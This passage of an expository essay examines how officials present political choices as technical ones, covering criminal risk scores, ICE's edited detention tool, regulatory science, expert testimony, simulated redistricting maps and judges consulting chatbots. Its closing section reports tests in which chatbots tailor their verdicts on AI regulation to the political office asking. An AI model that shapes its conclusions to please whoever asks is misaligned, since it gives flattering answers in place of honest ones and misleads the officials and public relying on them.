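Burgess's table shows how much the choice of predicted outcome matters. Of the men with 10 points, 34.1% violated parole, but only 14.8% committed a major violation. A board that counted only major violations would have put their risk at less than half as high. Modern scores usually predict rearrest, which counts some people who did nothing wrong. Predicting conviction would avoid many of those errors, but it would miss crimes that prosecutors dropped or never heard about.

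Police create arrest records, so the records partly reflect where police patrol. Suppose 100 people in each of two equally large districts sell drugs, and police catch 30 sellers in the heavily patrolled district and 15 in the other. A score trained on those arrests will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although people in both districts offend at the same rate. A more sophisticated model would estimate the same false difference more precisely.

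The choice of cut-off is the easiest to change without anyone noticing. In this invented example, a court scores 1,000 defendants from 1 to 10, and the model predicts their rearrests perfectly on average:

| Score | Defendants | Rearrested within a year if released |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| 4–5 | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| 6–7 | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| 8–10 | 150 | 75 (50%) |

If "high risk" starts at a score of 8, the label covers 150 defendants. If the court lowers the cutoff to 6, the label covers 300, although the model is the same and no defendant has become more dangerous. The share of the high-risk group who would be rearrested falls from 50% to 40%, and the number who would not be rearrested rises from 75 to 180. But the label now covers 120 of the 220 defendants who would be rearrested, up from 75.

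Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *L* be the harm from releasing someone who is then rearrested, *D* the harm from jailing someone who would not have been, and *p* the chance of rearrest. Jailing prevents more harm than it causes only if

p × L > (1 − p) × D

For people with a 50% chance, this means *L* must be larger than *D*. For people with a 30% chance, *L* must be more than two and a third times *D*. A legislature could defend either threshold. But an official who announces that an algorithm has found twice as many dangerous defendants is presenting a judgment about *L* and *D* as a fact about the defendants.

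Researchers developed Louisiana's TIGER risk-scoring system to help prison staff choose classes that might keep a prisoner from reoffending. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk can go before the parole board. In April 2025, ProPublica and Verite News reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him moderate risk. He had taken anger management classes and had a clean disciplinary record, but TIGER, like Burgess's table, relies on facts from before a person entered prison.

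### How immigration officials edited their detention score

Between 2012 and 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports immigrants, changed the factors, cut-offs and recommendations in its risk score, the Risk Classification Assessment. For many of the people it arrests, the law lets ICE choose between detention, release on a cash bond and release without one. Its regulations allow release if a person shows that they are not a danger and will probably attend their hearings. ICE tested the score in 2012 and rolled it out nationwide by early 2013. Officials promised more consistent decisions, and many immigrant advocates hoped it would reduce detention.

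For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules through Freedom of Information Act requests and a lawsuit, which took more than six years. The tool gave one score for danger and another for flight. A charge of drunk driving added 7 danger points even without a conviction. Living with close family or having a lawyer lowered the flight score, and having no stable address raised it. The tool sorted both scores into low, medium and high bands, then used a grid to turn them into a recommendation. It recommended release only for people who were low on both and left most middling cases to a supervisor. For people who were high on either, it recommended detention with the possibility of bond.

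Soon after the rollout, the tool was recommending release for 0.8% of people and detention without bond for 47%. Supervisors detained 76% without bond and released 10%. They were overriding the tool in about a quarter of cases. ICE responded in January 2014 by changing the tool. Headquarters told field offices that the new scoring would "strengthen alignment" with ICE's priorities and with the decisions supervisors were already making.

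The new cut-offs could change the recommendation for a person whose score stayed the same. For example, a man with a drunk-driving charge (7 points) and a recent minor conviction (2 points) would have 9 danger points. In 2013 he was a medium risk, because the high band began at 12. From January 2014 it began at 9, so he became a high risk. If his flight risk was medium both times, the recommendation changed from "supervisor to determine" to detention without bond. Some of the changes were lenient, and people with a low danger score and a medium flight score were now recommended for release. But Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the stricter danger levels on new crimes by people it had released. ICE had instead fitted the tool to the habits of the supervisors it was supposed to guide.

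A year later the Obama administration rewrote the flight score to match its new enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without permission after January 1, 2014 got 14 points, and 9 was enough for a high-risk rating. ICE stopped counting several signs of actual flight risk, including whether someone had broken bond or absconded before. The new version helped some people, since it no longer counted ordinary traffic offences and usually recommended release for immigrants outside the priority groups. But officers now saw entry after a date chosen for enforcement policy presented as a flight risk. The revision also stopped the tool from recommending bond, and most people who would have received that recommendation were now recommended for detention without bond.

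Donald Trump's border order of January 2017 called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing immigrants while their cases are pending. By the middle of that year, ICE had deleted the tool's option to recommend release. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the deletion in a June 2018 statement carried by Defense One (2018). The ABA Journal also reported that the department had tied the change to Trump's order. An ICE spokesman told VICE, for *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, that the tool could still recommend bond or refer a case to an officer. But the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained show that the bond option had been removed in 2015. If so, the tool could only recommend detention or make no recommendation. ICE still calculated both risk scores, but the tool could not recommend release even for a person rated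 low risk on both.

### The New York release rates

On February 28, 2020, Jose Velesaca, whom ICE had arrested in New York that January, became the lead plaintiff in a suit against its New York office. The plaintiffs alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced policy of detaining nearly everyone. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed ICE's own records for them. Hellerstein (2020), in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the federal judge's written opinion, sets out his figures:

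| Decision by the New York office | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| All cases: bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low danger and low flight risk: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low danger and low flight risk: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
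| Low danger and low flight risk: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

ICE denied that it had such a policy. Its lawyers said the tool was sending more cases to supervisors, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved a conviction or a pending charge. Hellerstein replied that neither point explained the sudden fall in releases, because ICE had not shown that the people it arrested had changed around 2017. He acknowledged that courts owe deference to an agency's technical expertise, but wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". On March 31, 2020, he ordered the New York office to stop applying release standards stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017.

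The figures do not prove that deleting the word "release" caused the fall. Hellerstein declined to date the change more precisely than between 2015 and 2017, and the office had detained more than half of low-risk people even when the tool could recommend release. Supervisors could also release anyone they chose. The deletion probably followed a policy that ICE had already settled on. The tool still helped the government in court, where its lawyers argued that each person received individual consideration because a supervisor decided "after using a computerized risk assessment tool." By then, according to the plaintiffs, the only substantive recommendation the tool could make was detention without bond. ICE had steered the assessment and then cited its use as evidence that the decisions were fair.

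The parties settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to consider each person for release. The plaintiffs returned to court in March 2025, saying that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Joe Biden was president for most of that period. Hellerstein later ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, Newsday reported, and The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that ICE must accept monitoring until it complies. A separate government audit, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, recommended that ICE adopt a formal policy on when officers should use the tool and how to justify departing from it.

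### *State v. Loomis* and the secret score

Velesaca's lawyers could use ICE's data because the agency had to hand it over. Eric Loomis had less information when he challenged a score called COMPAS, which the private company Northpointe had developed. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied that, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report to the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him as a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores, along with his record and the seriousness of the crime, when sentencing him to six years in prison.

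Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account and that it described how often people like him reoffended, when he was entitled to a sentence based on his own conduct.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and said that the score could not be the determining factor in whether a person could be supervised safely in the community. It also required every report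 that includes COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

- the company's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular monitoring and updating;
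- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment argued that such warnings probably wouldn't help, because they don't tell a judge how much to discount the risk score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

The warning about minority offenders concerned a dispute that more data could not have settled. In May 2016, ProPublica had reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both can be true if the groups' rearrest rates differ. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have rearrest rates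 of 50% and 30%. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of those it flags are rearrested. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who would not have been rearrested, or 40%, but only 120 of the 700 in the second, or 17%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a general proof in 2017 that when rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score cannot equalise all of these measures. Calling the score accurate does not settle which kind of equality matters more, so someone has to decide.

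### The evidence for scores and Harcourt's objection

Judges and parole boards make predictions too, and their methods are even harder to inspect than COMPAS. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' judgments with simple statistical rules. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%.

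For bail, the best-known evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would miss court, because New York law told judges to consider only that risk. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been free, so the researchers relied on differences between judges, who receive cases more or less at random but release different shares of defendants. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results.

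In the simulation, the model could cut missed court dates and other crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. These gains are an upper limit because the simulation assumes that judges follow the model. In Kentucky, many judges drifted back to their old habits after a law required them to consider a score.

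Scores also leave a record, which allowed the plaintiffs in New York to show that ICE had detained 310 of the 322 people its own tool had rated low risk. Without the tool, the agency could have said that each of them had seemed dangerous to an experienced officer.

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Against Prediction* that accuracy is the wrong test. If police concentrate on a group that a model rates as risky, they will make more arrests in it, and those arrests will seem to confirm the rating. In the example of the two drug districts, if police use the biased score to decide where to patrol, they will keep catching twice as many sellers in the first district, and new data will not correct the error.

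Targeting can also increase crime. Suppose police move 100 stops from one group to another, which prevents five crimes in the second group but leads to eight more in the first. Crime rises by three, even if the police followed an accurate prediction. Harcourt argues that the result depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, which a risk score does not measure. He also objects that prediction changes the purpose of punishment, because people serve extra time for what others like them have done.

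These objections are strongest against scores that predict arrests and are used to lengthen punishment. They are weaker against scores that predict missed court dates, because courts record every absence and police patrols affect the figures much less. Even then, a court could respond to a high score by texting the defendant reminders instead of jailing them. In a 2020 study, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates for low-level offences in New York City by about a fifth.

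## How agencies and courts borrow the authority of experts and simulations

In the New York detention case, Judge Hellerstein acknowledged that courts owe deference to an agency's technical expertise. Because deferring means accepting the agency's judgment in place of the court's own, officials have a reason to describe a political choice as a technical one. ICE failed in that case because its own data contradicted its claims. Agencies that regulate chemicals and air pollution are harder to catch doing this, because few of the judges who review their work can tell the science from the political choices.

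### The science charade

The law professor Wendy Wagner (1995) named this practice in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*. In a science charade, an agency exaggerates how much science contributed to a standard so that its officials don't have to answer for the policy choices behind it.

The charade is possible because scientists can answer only part of the legal question. Suppose researchers give a chemical to *n* animals at the dose that people receive, and no animal develops a tumour. They can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in *n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce no tumours about 5% of the time. To show that the risk is below one in a million, they would need about three million animals, and another three million for comparison. Nobody runs such an experiment, so researchers give large doses to far fewer animals and use a mathematical curve to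 estimate the effect of small doses.

Several curves can fit the high-dose results about equally well and still disagree about low doses. For the sweetener saccharin, the estimated risk from the same intake ran from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the curve. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of this kind "trans-science", because people can put them to science but science cannot answer them. Wagner's example is a limit on formaldehyde in drinking water, for an agency that has already settled on a cancer risk of one in a million:

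| Question | How the agency can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do all tumours in the test animals count, or only malignant ones? | Policy |
| How many tumours do high doses cause in the animals? | Experiment |
| Which curve extends the result to low doses? | Policy, within the range that theory allows |
| How much more sensitive are people than animals? | Policy, often an assumption of 100 times |
| How much water does an adult drink in a day? | Measurement |
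| How much formaldehyde does the body absorb? | Scientific models, then a policy choice among them |

Because the two kinds of question alternate, a reader who is not a specialist will probably take the whole chain for science.

In the EPA's 1979 ozone standard, the scientific findings can be separated from the policy choice. The Clean Air Act told the agency to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The EPA treated harm as virtually certain at 0.15 parts per million, but it could not find a level below which sensitive people were safe, and its scientists left a range of defensible limits from 0.08 to 0.25. The science could not narrow the range further, so Douglas Costle, Jimmy Carter's EPA administrator, had to choose a number. White House economists wanted a looser limit, while an assistant administrator who had come from an environmental group wanted to keep the existing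 0.08. The EPA had proposed 0.10, and less than seven months later Costle settled on 0.12. He later called the decision "a value judgment".

The published rule did not disclose that 0.12 was a compromise between economists and health advocates. After some fifteen pages of medical evidence, the EPA credited the number to the "informed scientific judgment" of its administrator, Costle, and gave the economic effects four sentences. The agency read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider costs, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1980, as the Supreme Court did in 2001. If Costle had admitted the compromise, he would have given a court grounds to strike the number down. Congress shares the blame because it asked for a scientific answer that scientists could not complete. Wagner doubts that such laws explain much of the wider pattern, though, because courts had read only two of them as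 excluding cost and feasibility.

Costle disguised a choice that he made after the scientists had run out of answers. In the worst cases, officials decide first and look for the science afterwards. Wagner's main example is the Reagan EPA's refusal in 1982 to regulate formaldehyde as a toxic substance. John Todhunter, the assistant administrator responsible, insisted that assessing the risk was a scientific matter, but his memo departed from the agency's usual assumptions about cancer without identifying the departures. Norton Nelson, a professor of environmental medicine, told Congress that the memo took "an extreme position" on every issue, always towards finding the data insignificant. Todhunter's memo fits the definition of laundered authority more closely than Costle's rule does.

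Outside groups could expose the charade, but they often prefer to join it. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would cause 240 cancers per million children who ate average amounts of treated food. The NRDC differed from the EPA mainly over how potent the chemical was and how much fruit children ate. The available evidence allowed either view, but the NRDC presented its figure as a finding. An industry-funded group replied with an advertisement that said there was no scientific evidence of harm. Neither group told the public that the dispute was about assumptions. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad 2003) called Wagner's diagnosis "fundamentally correct in many cases," even though Conrad was then a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers.

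### What judges ask of agencies

According to Wagner, judges almost force agencies into the charade, because they demand technical reasons and then don't examine them closely. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which causes cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had admitted that nobody could calculate the risk at low doses, but the lead opinion required it to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Agencies learned to supply numbers, even ones their own staff doubted.

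Three years later, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, the justices reviewed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that required licensing boards to assume permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. No permanent repository existed, so nobody could test the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for a unanimous court that judges must be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. She also called the assumption a "policy judgment". The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had overestimated other releases to compensate, so admitting the uncertainty did not hurt its case. But an agency lawyer reading the opinion would notice that O'Connor gave the assumption her strongest deference when she described it as a scientific prediction, not as a policy judgment.

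Judges sometimes reject an agency's official justification. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the record showed that he had already wanted the question and then looked for an agency to request it. Chief Justice John Roberts called the explanation "contrived". Ross's opponents succeeded because they had obtained internal emails, which challengers to a regulation rarely get.

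Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Chief Justice Roberts noted that courts still defer to agencies on factual findings and policymaking, and that Congress can still give agencies discretion.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court strengthened the deference that remained. A lower court had faulted a federal board for approving an 88-mile railway in Utah without studying the oil drilling and refining it would encourage. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges must defer to an agency's decisions about the scope of an environmental study, and repeated the rule from *Baltimore Gas* about scientific judgments.

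Together, the two rulings give agencies more reason to rest their cases on factual findings rather than on interpretations of a statute. If a hypothetical agency wanted to control pollution from farm ponds and argued that the word "waters" in a statute includes ponds, a judge would now decide the question without deferring to the agency. If it argued that pollution from ponds reaches rivers in harmful amounts, the judge would ask only whether the finding is reasonable. Before 2024, the agency could have expected deference on both arguments.

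Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Emily Hammond Meazell argued in *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science* (2011) that extreme deference to science encourages agencies to hide their policy choices in it. By her reasoning, a wider gap between the two kinds of review should make this problem worse. Adrian Vermeule expects a smaller change. He argued in *Chevron by Any Other Name* (2024) that judges will now find that Congress delegated discretion in many of the places where they used to find ambiguity. If so, agencies have less reason to present policy choices as science. Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters, in *The Great Unsettling* (2025), think it is too early to predict the effects of *Loper Bright* with any confidence.

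Richard Pierce reviewed studies of court decisions in 2011 and found that agencies won about 70% of the time, whichever standard of review the judges named. The incentive to call a choice technical has probably grown, but Pierce's figures suggest that the label would save few rules. Technical reasons also get an agency deference only if it answers its critics. The day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court suspended an EPA plan on air pollution that crosses state lines because the agency had probably failed to answer an objection to its method.

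### Boswell's three uses of knowledge

Governments also commission research that no court will ever review, so fear of judges cannot be the whole explanation. *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), by the political scientist Christina Boswell, distinguishes three ways organisations use knowledge. An organisation uses knowledge instrumentally when the findings help it decide what to do. It uses knowledge to legitimise itself when having research raises its standing, whatever the findings are. It uses knowledge to substantiate a position when it already holds that position and wants support against opponents.

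Boswell tested the distinction on immigration policy, comparing the research done for the British Home Office, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, and the European Commission. Officials seldom admit to wanting research for show, so she looked for signs of each use. She expected an office that wanted to solve problems to connect its researchers with decision-makers and care about the findings. An office that wanted standing would care more about having a respectable research unit and publicizing it. An office fighting over a policy would commission research on the points in dispute.

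She found that the symbolic uses mattered at least as much as problem-solving. The German office had recently taken on new responsibilities, and its research unit helped its reputation more than its decisions. The method depends on inferring motives from organisation charts, publications and interviews, and three institutions in one policy field are a small sample. Even so, it gives outsiders evidence to look for other than an admission.

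Only some of this is laundering. A ministry that sets up a research institute to look serious may leave its researchers entirely free, and a minister who holds a view can honestly quote a study that supports it. It becomes laundering when they influence the findings or suppress those they dislike, then present what remains as independent. Todhunter's memo did this, and the American tariff formula of 2025 came close, because officials cited an economist's research to justify a constant it did not support.

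### Psychiatrists in the witness box

At trial, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine the expert, which should make borrowed authority easier to expose. The Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, a death penalty case decided one month after *Baltimore Gas*. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, the jurors also had to find that he would probably commit further violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

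The American Psychiatric Association urged the court to bar such testimony, saying in its brief that psychiatrists who predicted long-term violence were wrong in about two cases out of three. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that a jury could tell good testimony from bad. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors would find a doctor's words almost impossible to discount when a life was at stake. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, and the association expelled Grigson in 1995.

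The court had let Grigson testify with the authority of a profession that had formally refused to support such predictions. The jurors' decision was partly moral, because they had to judge how much danger justifies an execution. Grigson's certainty let them avoid that judgment. If his predictions were right one time in three, as the association's figures implied, a juror who knew it would have had to ask whether a one-third chance of danger was enough.

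Ten years later Blackmun wrote the opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which set a new test for scientific testimony in federal courts. Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and lower courts had excluded their experts because other scientists did not generally accept the experts' methods. Blackmun made general acceptance only one consideration. He told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and also ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often it gives the wrong answer. Grigson's method would have done poorly on all of these. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules stressed that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony is probably reliable.

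*Daubert* does not fully resolve the problem in *Barefoot*. It does not bind state courts, and federal judges need not apply the ordinary evidence rules when a jury considers a death sentence. Texas's highest criminal court did hold in 2010, in *Coble v. State*, that a psychiatrist's prediction of future danger was too unreliable to admit, but it upheld the death sentence because it concluded that the testimony had made no difference. *Daubert* also does not apply to agencies when they write regulations, so a study that a trial judge would exclude can still support a national standard.

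In August 2025, the federal courts' rules committee published for comment a draft Rule 707 that would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability test as expert testimony. Without such a rule, a lawyer could present a program's conclusion to a jury with no witness able to explain or defend it, much as no one could explain Eric Loomis's COMPAS score to him.

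### Computer-drawn maps as a neutral standard

Computer simulation has played a larger role in disputes over electoral districts than in any other constitutional disputes. An expert programs a computer to draw thousands of maps that meet a state's criteria, such as equal populations and compact shapes, and then compares the real map with this collection, known as an ensemble.

Ensembles of simulated maps can expose partisan steering. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), one expert generated 3,000 maps of North Carolina using the legislature's own criteria except partisan advantage. Every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the map the Republican legislature adopted. The Supreme Court did not dispute that the adopted map was partisan, but held that federal judges have no standard for deciding how much partisanship is too much.

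In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama wanted to use an ensemble differently, as the definition of fairness. About 27% of its people were Black, and one of its seven congressional districts had a Black majority. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act bars electoral arrangements that give voters of one race less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they prefer. Alabama proposed a "race-neutral benchmark", which the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) called the centrepiece of its case. Under this test, a program would draw millions of maps without using racial data, and the state's own map would comply with Section 2 if it had about as many majority-Black districts as the typical simulated map.

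Justice Clarence Thomas made a serious argument for the proposed benchmark in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling, pointing out that nobody can say a vote has been diluted without saying what it has been diluted from. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, rejected the benchmark. One expert's two million maps used outdated census figures and left out criteria that Alabama followed, and another's 30,000 also ignored some of the state's guidelines. Roberts declined to have judges referee "a contest of computers when there is no reliable way to determine who wins". According to NCSL's *Legal Update Allen v Milligan*, a summary for state legislators, he also found that the focus on simulated maps conflicted with the law's instruction to consider all the circumstances.

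A deeper objection is that a program without racial data is not neutral between races. If Black voters are a minority in most parts of a state and white voters consistently vote against their candidates, maps drawn without regard to race will leave most Black voters outnumbered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The US Supreme Court Upholds the Voting Rights Act, and Election Science* called it a "false premise" that racial blindness is neutral. It still recommended ensembles to show what a state gives up when it favours one criterion over another. A contributor to the Election Law Blog added that the alternative maps plaintiffs have to submit already gave section 2 a benchmark.

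Three years later, the computer had a larger role in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and its 2022 map gave them a majority in one of six districts. After a federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the legislature drew a second majority-Black district. Other voters sued, calling the new map a racial gerrymander, and on April 29 six justices agreed with them. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Act had not required the second district, so the state did not have a good enough reason to use race in drawing it.

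Alito explained what the law requires by comparing it to the settings in a mapmaker's algorithm. Some settings are compulsory, such as equal populations. Others are up to the legislature, which may choose to keep counties whole, protect incumbents or "promote the prospects of a particular political party". Section 2 guarantees a minority voter only the opportunity that results when the state applies its own permitted settings. People who challenge a map must now offer an alternative, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's legitimate goals equally well, including its partisan ones.

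In a hypothetical state, a program draws 1,000 maps using only population and compactness, and 300 of them contain a second majority-Black district. The legislature then adds a partisan setting that requires all six seats to be safe for Republicans. If nearly all Black voters in the state vote for Democrats, none of those 300 maps meets the new requirement, even though no voter has moved or changed their vote.

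Dissenting in *Callais*, Justice Elena Kagan imagined a circular district, 90% Black, that a legislature cuts into six slices and attaches to six white districts. Before the ruling, a picture of the old district would have been enough to begin a lawsuit. Now the state can reply that it wanted six Republican seats and that no map with a majority-Black district will achieve that. She complained that the majority described this as "updating" the law, as if by "a few technical tweaks".

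Alito also worried about disguise, and argued that litigants had an incentive to present partisan complaints as racial ones because *Rucho* had closed the federal courts to complaints about partisan maps. He still left plaintiffs a way to win. Judges could infer a racial motive if a state's algorithm produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the state could give no legitimate reason for rejecting them all.

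Louisiana was open about protecting Republican incumbents, so its map is a poor example of a partisan decision made to look objective. The risk is in how later states will use the ruling. A partisan target is now one of the simulation settings, alongside equal population, even though the Constitution requires equal population and the partisan target is only the legislature's preference. Kagan warned that a state could name whatever goal protected its map. An ensemble of simulated maps built on that goal would then seem to prove that the state's map was the natural result of neutral rules.

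### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Judges have also begun to consult AI directly. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court in Atlanta had to decide whether an insurer should defend a landscaper against a family's lawsuit over an in-ground trampoline. One issue was whether installing the trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom didn't think photographs of the work looked like landscaping, but dictionaries had not settled the matter. He asked ChatGPT, which gave a sensible definition and classified the installation as landscaping. Google's chatbot gave the same answer. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges might use LLMs as one tool among several for finding a word's ordinary meaning.

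Newsom reasoned that the models learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing and that anyone can use them cheaply. He also published his questions and discussed the dangers, including invented answers and lawyers who might hunt for a favourable prompt. He did well on the tests for honest reliance because he disclosed his method and reported an answer that went against his first impression. A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The answers shared the same core meaning but varied slightly in wording, which he took as a good sign, since people also define words a little differently.

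Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether it is consistent, but not whether another fair question would get a different answer. In larger experiments for *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' interpretations depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, how he converted the output into a judgment, and how developers had trained the model. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues likewise found that changing the form of a question could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers matched those of ordinary people only weakly or moderately, and some models did much worse than others.

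Later models may well give more consistent answers, but that would not meet the objection Brandon Waldon and colleagues raised in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025). They argue that a chatbot's answer is not a sample of how people speak, because companies adjust their models after the initial training to make the answers helpful and acceptable. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein similarly distinguish between whether a method gives the same result each time and whether the result measures what the judge wants to know. A perfectly consistent chatbot could still fail the second test.

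James Brudney and Lawrence Baum found in *Oasis or Mirage* (2013) that Supreme Court justices picked among dictionaries and definitions in an ad hoc way, often to support conclusions they had reached by other means. A judge who wants a particular meaning can choose among chatbots in the same way, and can also reword the question. Opponents can look up a dictionary definition that the judge passed over, but they can't see prompts that the judge tried and left out. Once a company has withdrawn or updated the model, they also can't rerun the published prompts on the same version.

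## How a chatbot's answer follows the person who asks

Judge Newsom published the questions he asked, but most people who consult a chatbot share only the answer. Using the library closure as an example, the table lists the points at which the person asking can change the answer, in many cases by accident.

| Where the answer can shift | Example | Can it happen without intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Should we close the underused Hillcrest branch?" | Yes, because people use their own side's vocabulary out of habit |
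| Breadth | "Which branch should close?" leaves out shorter hours at both | Yes |
| Undefined terms | "Which branch gives better value?" | Yes |
| Stated audience | "I am briefing the finance committee" | Yes, and some official guidance recommends it |
| Forced format | "Answer Riverside or Hillcrest, nothing else" | Yes, for instance to fill in a spreadsheet |
| Choice of model | The aide picks a chatbot known to favour savings | Yes, since many staff use whatever their employer supplies |
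| Repeated tries | The aide asks until the answer is Hillcrest | Partly, since people may recheck only the answers that surprise them |
| Selective quotation | The memo quotes the verdict and drops the caveats | Partly, since each summary of a summary loses detail |

Undefined terms are easy to miss. In their June 2026 guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh imagine a transport official who asks a chatbot for the "best" way to reduce city traffic. The chatbot recommends charging drivers, calling this the most efficient solution. When the official asks how to reduce traffic while limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible, but in the first the chatbot took "best" to mean "most efficient", which nobody in the ministry had decided. A forced format is just as easy to overlook. The yes-or-no format that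 DOGE staff used on the humanities grants, for example, ruled out "it depends".

### Two offices, two verdicts

In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, published tests of whether LLMs' answers change with the stated audience. Governments rarely release their officials' prompts, so the researchers wrote prompts like those they expected officials to use. They varied details such as a minister's name or the source of an argument, automatically sent the variants to several LLMs, and compared the answers using other LLMs and some manual reading.

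In one test, a policy analyst preparing for a parliamentary hearing asks a chatbot to help answer two emails about regulating AI. One comes from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, which worries that big companies will entrench their power without strong rules. The other comes from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU, which worries that sweeping rules will burden smaller firms. Both offices say they want to be evidence-based and ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution, both with "Medium" confidence.

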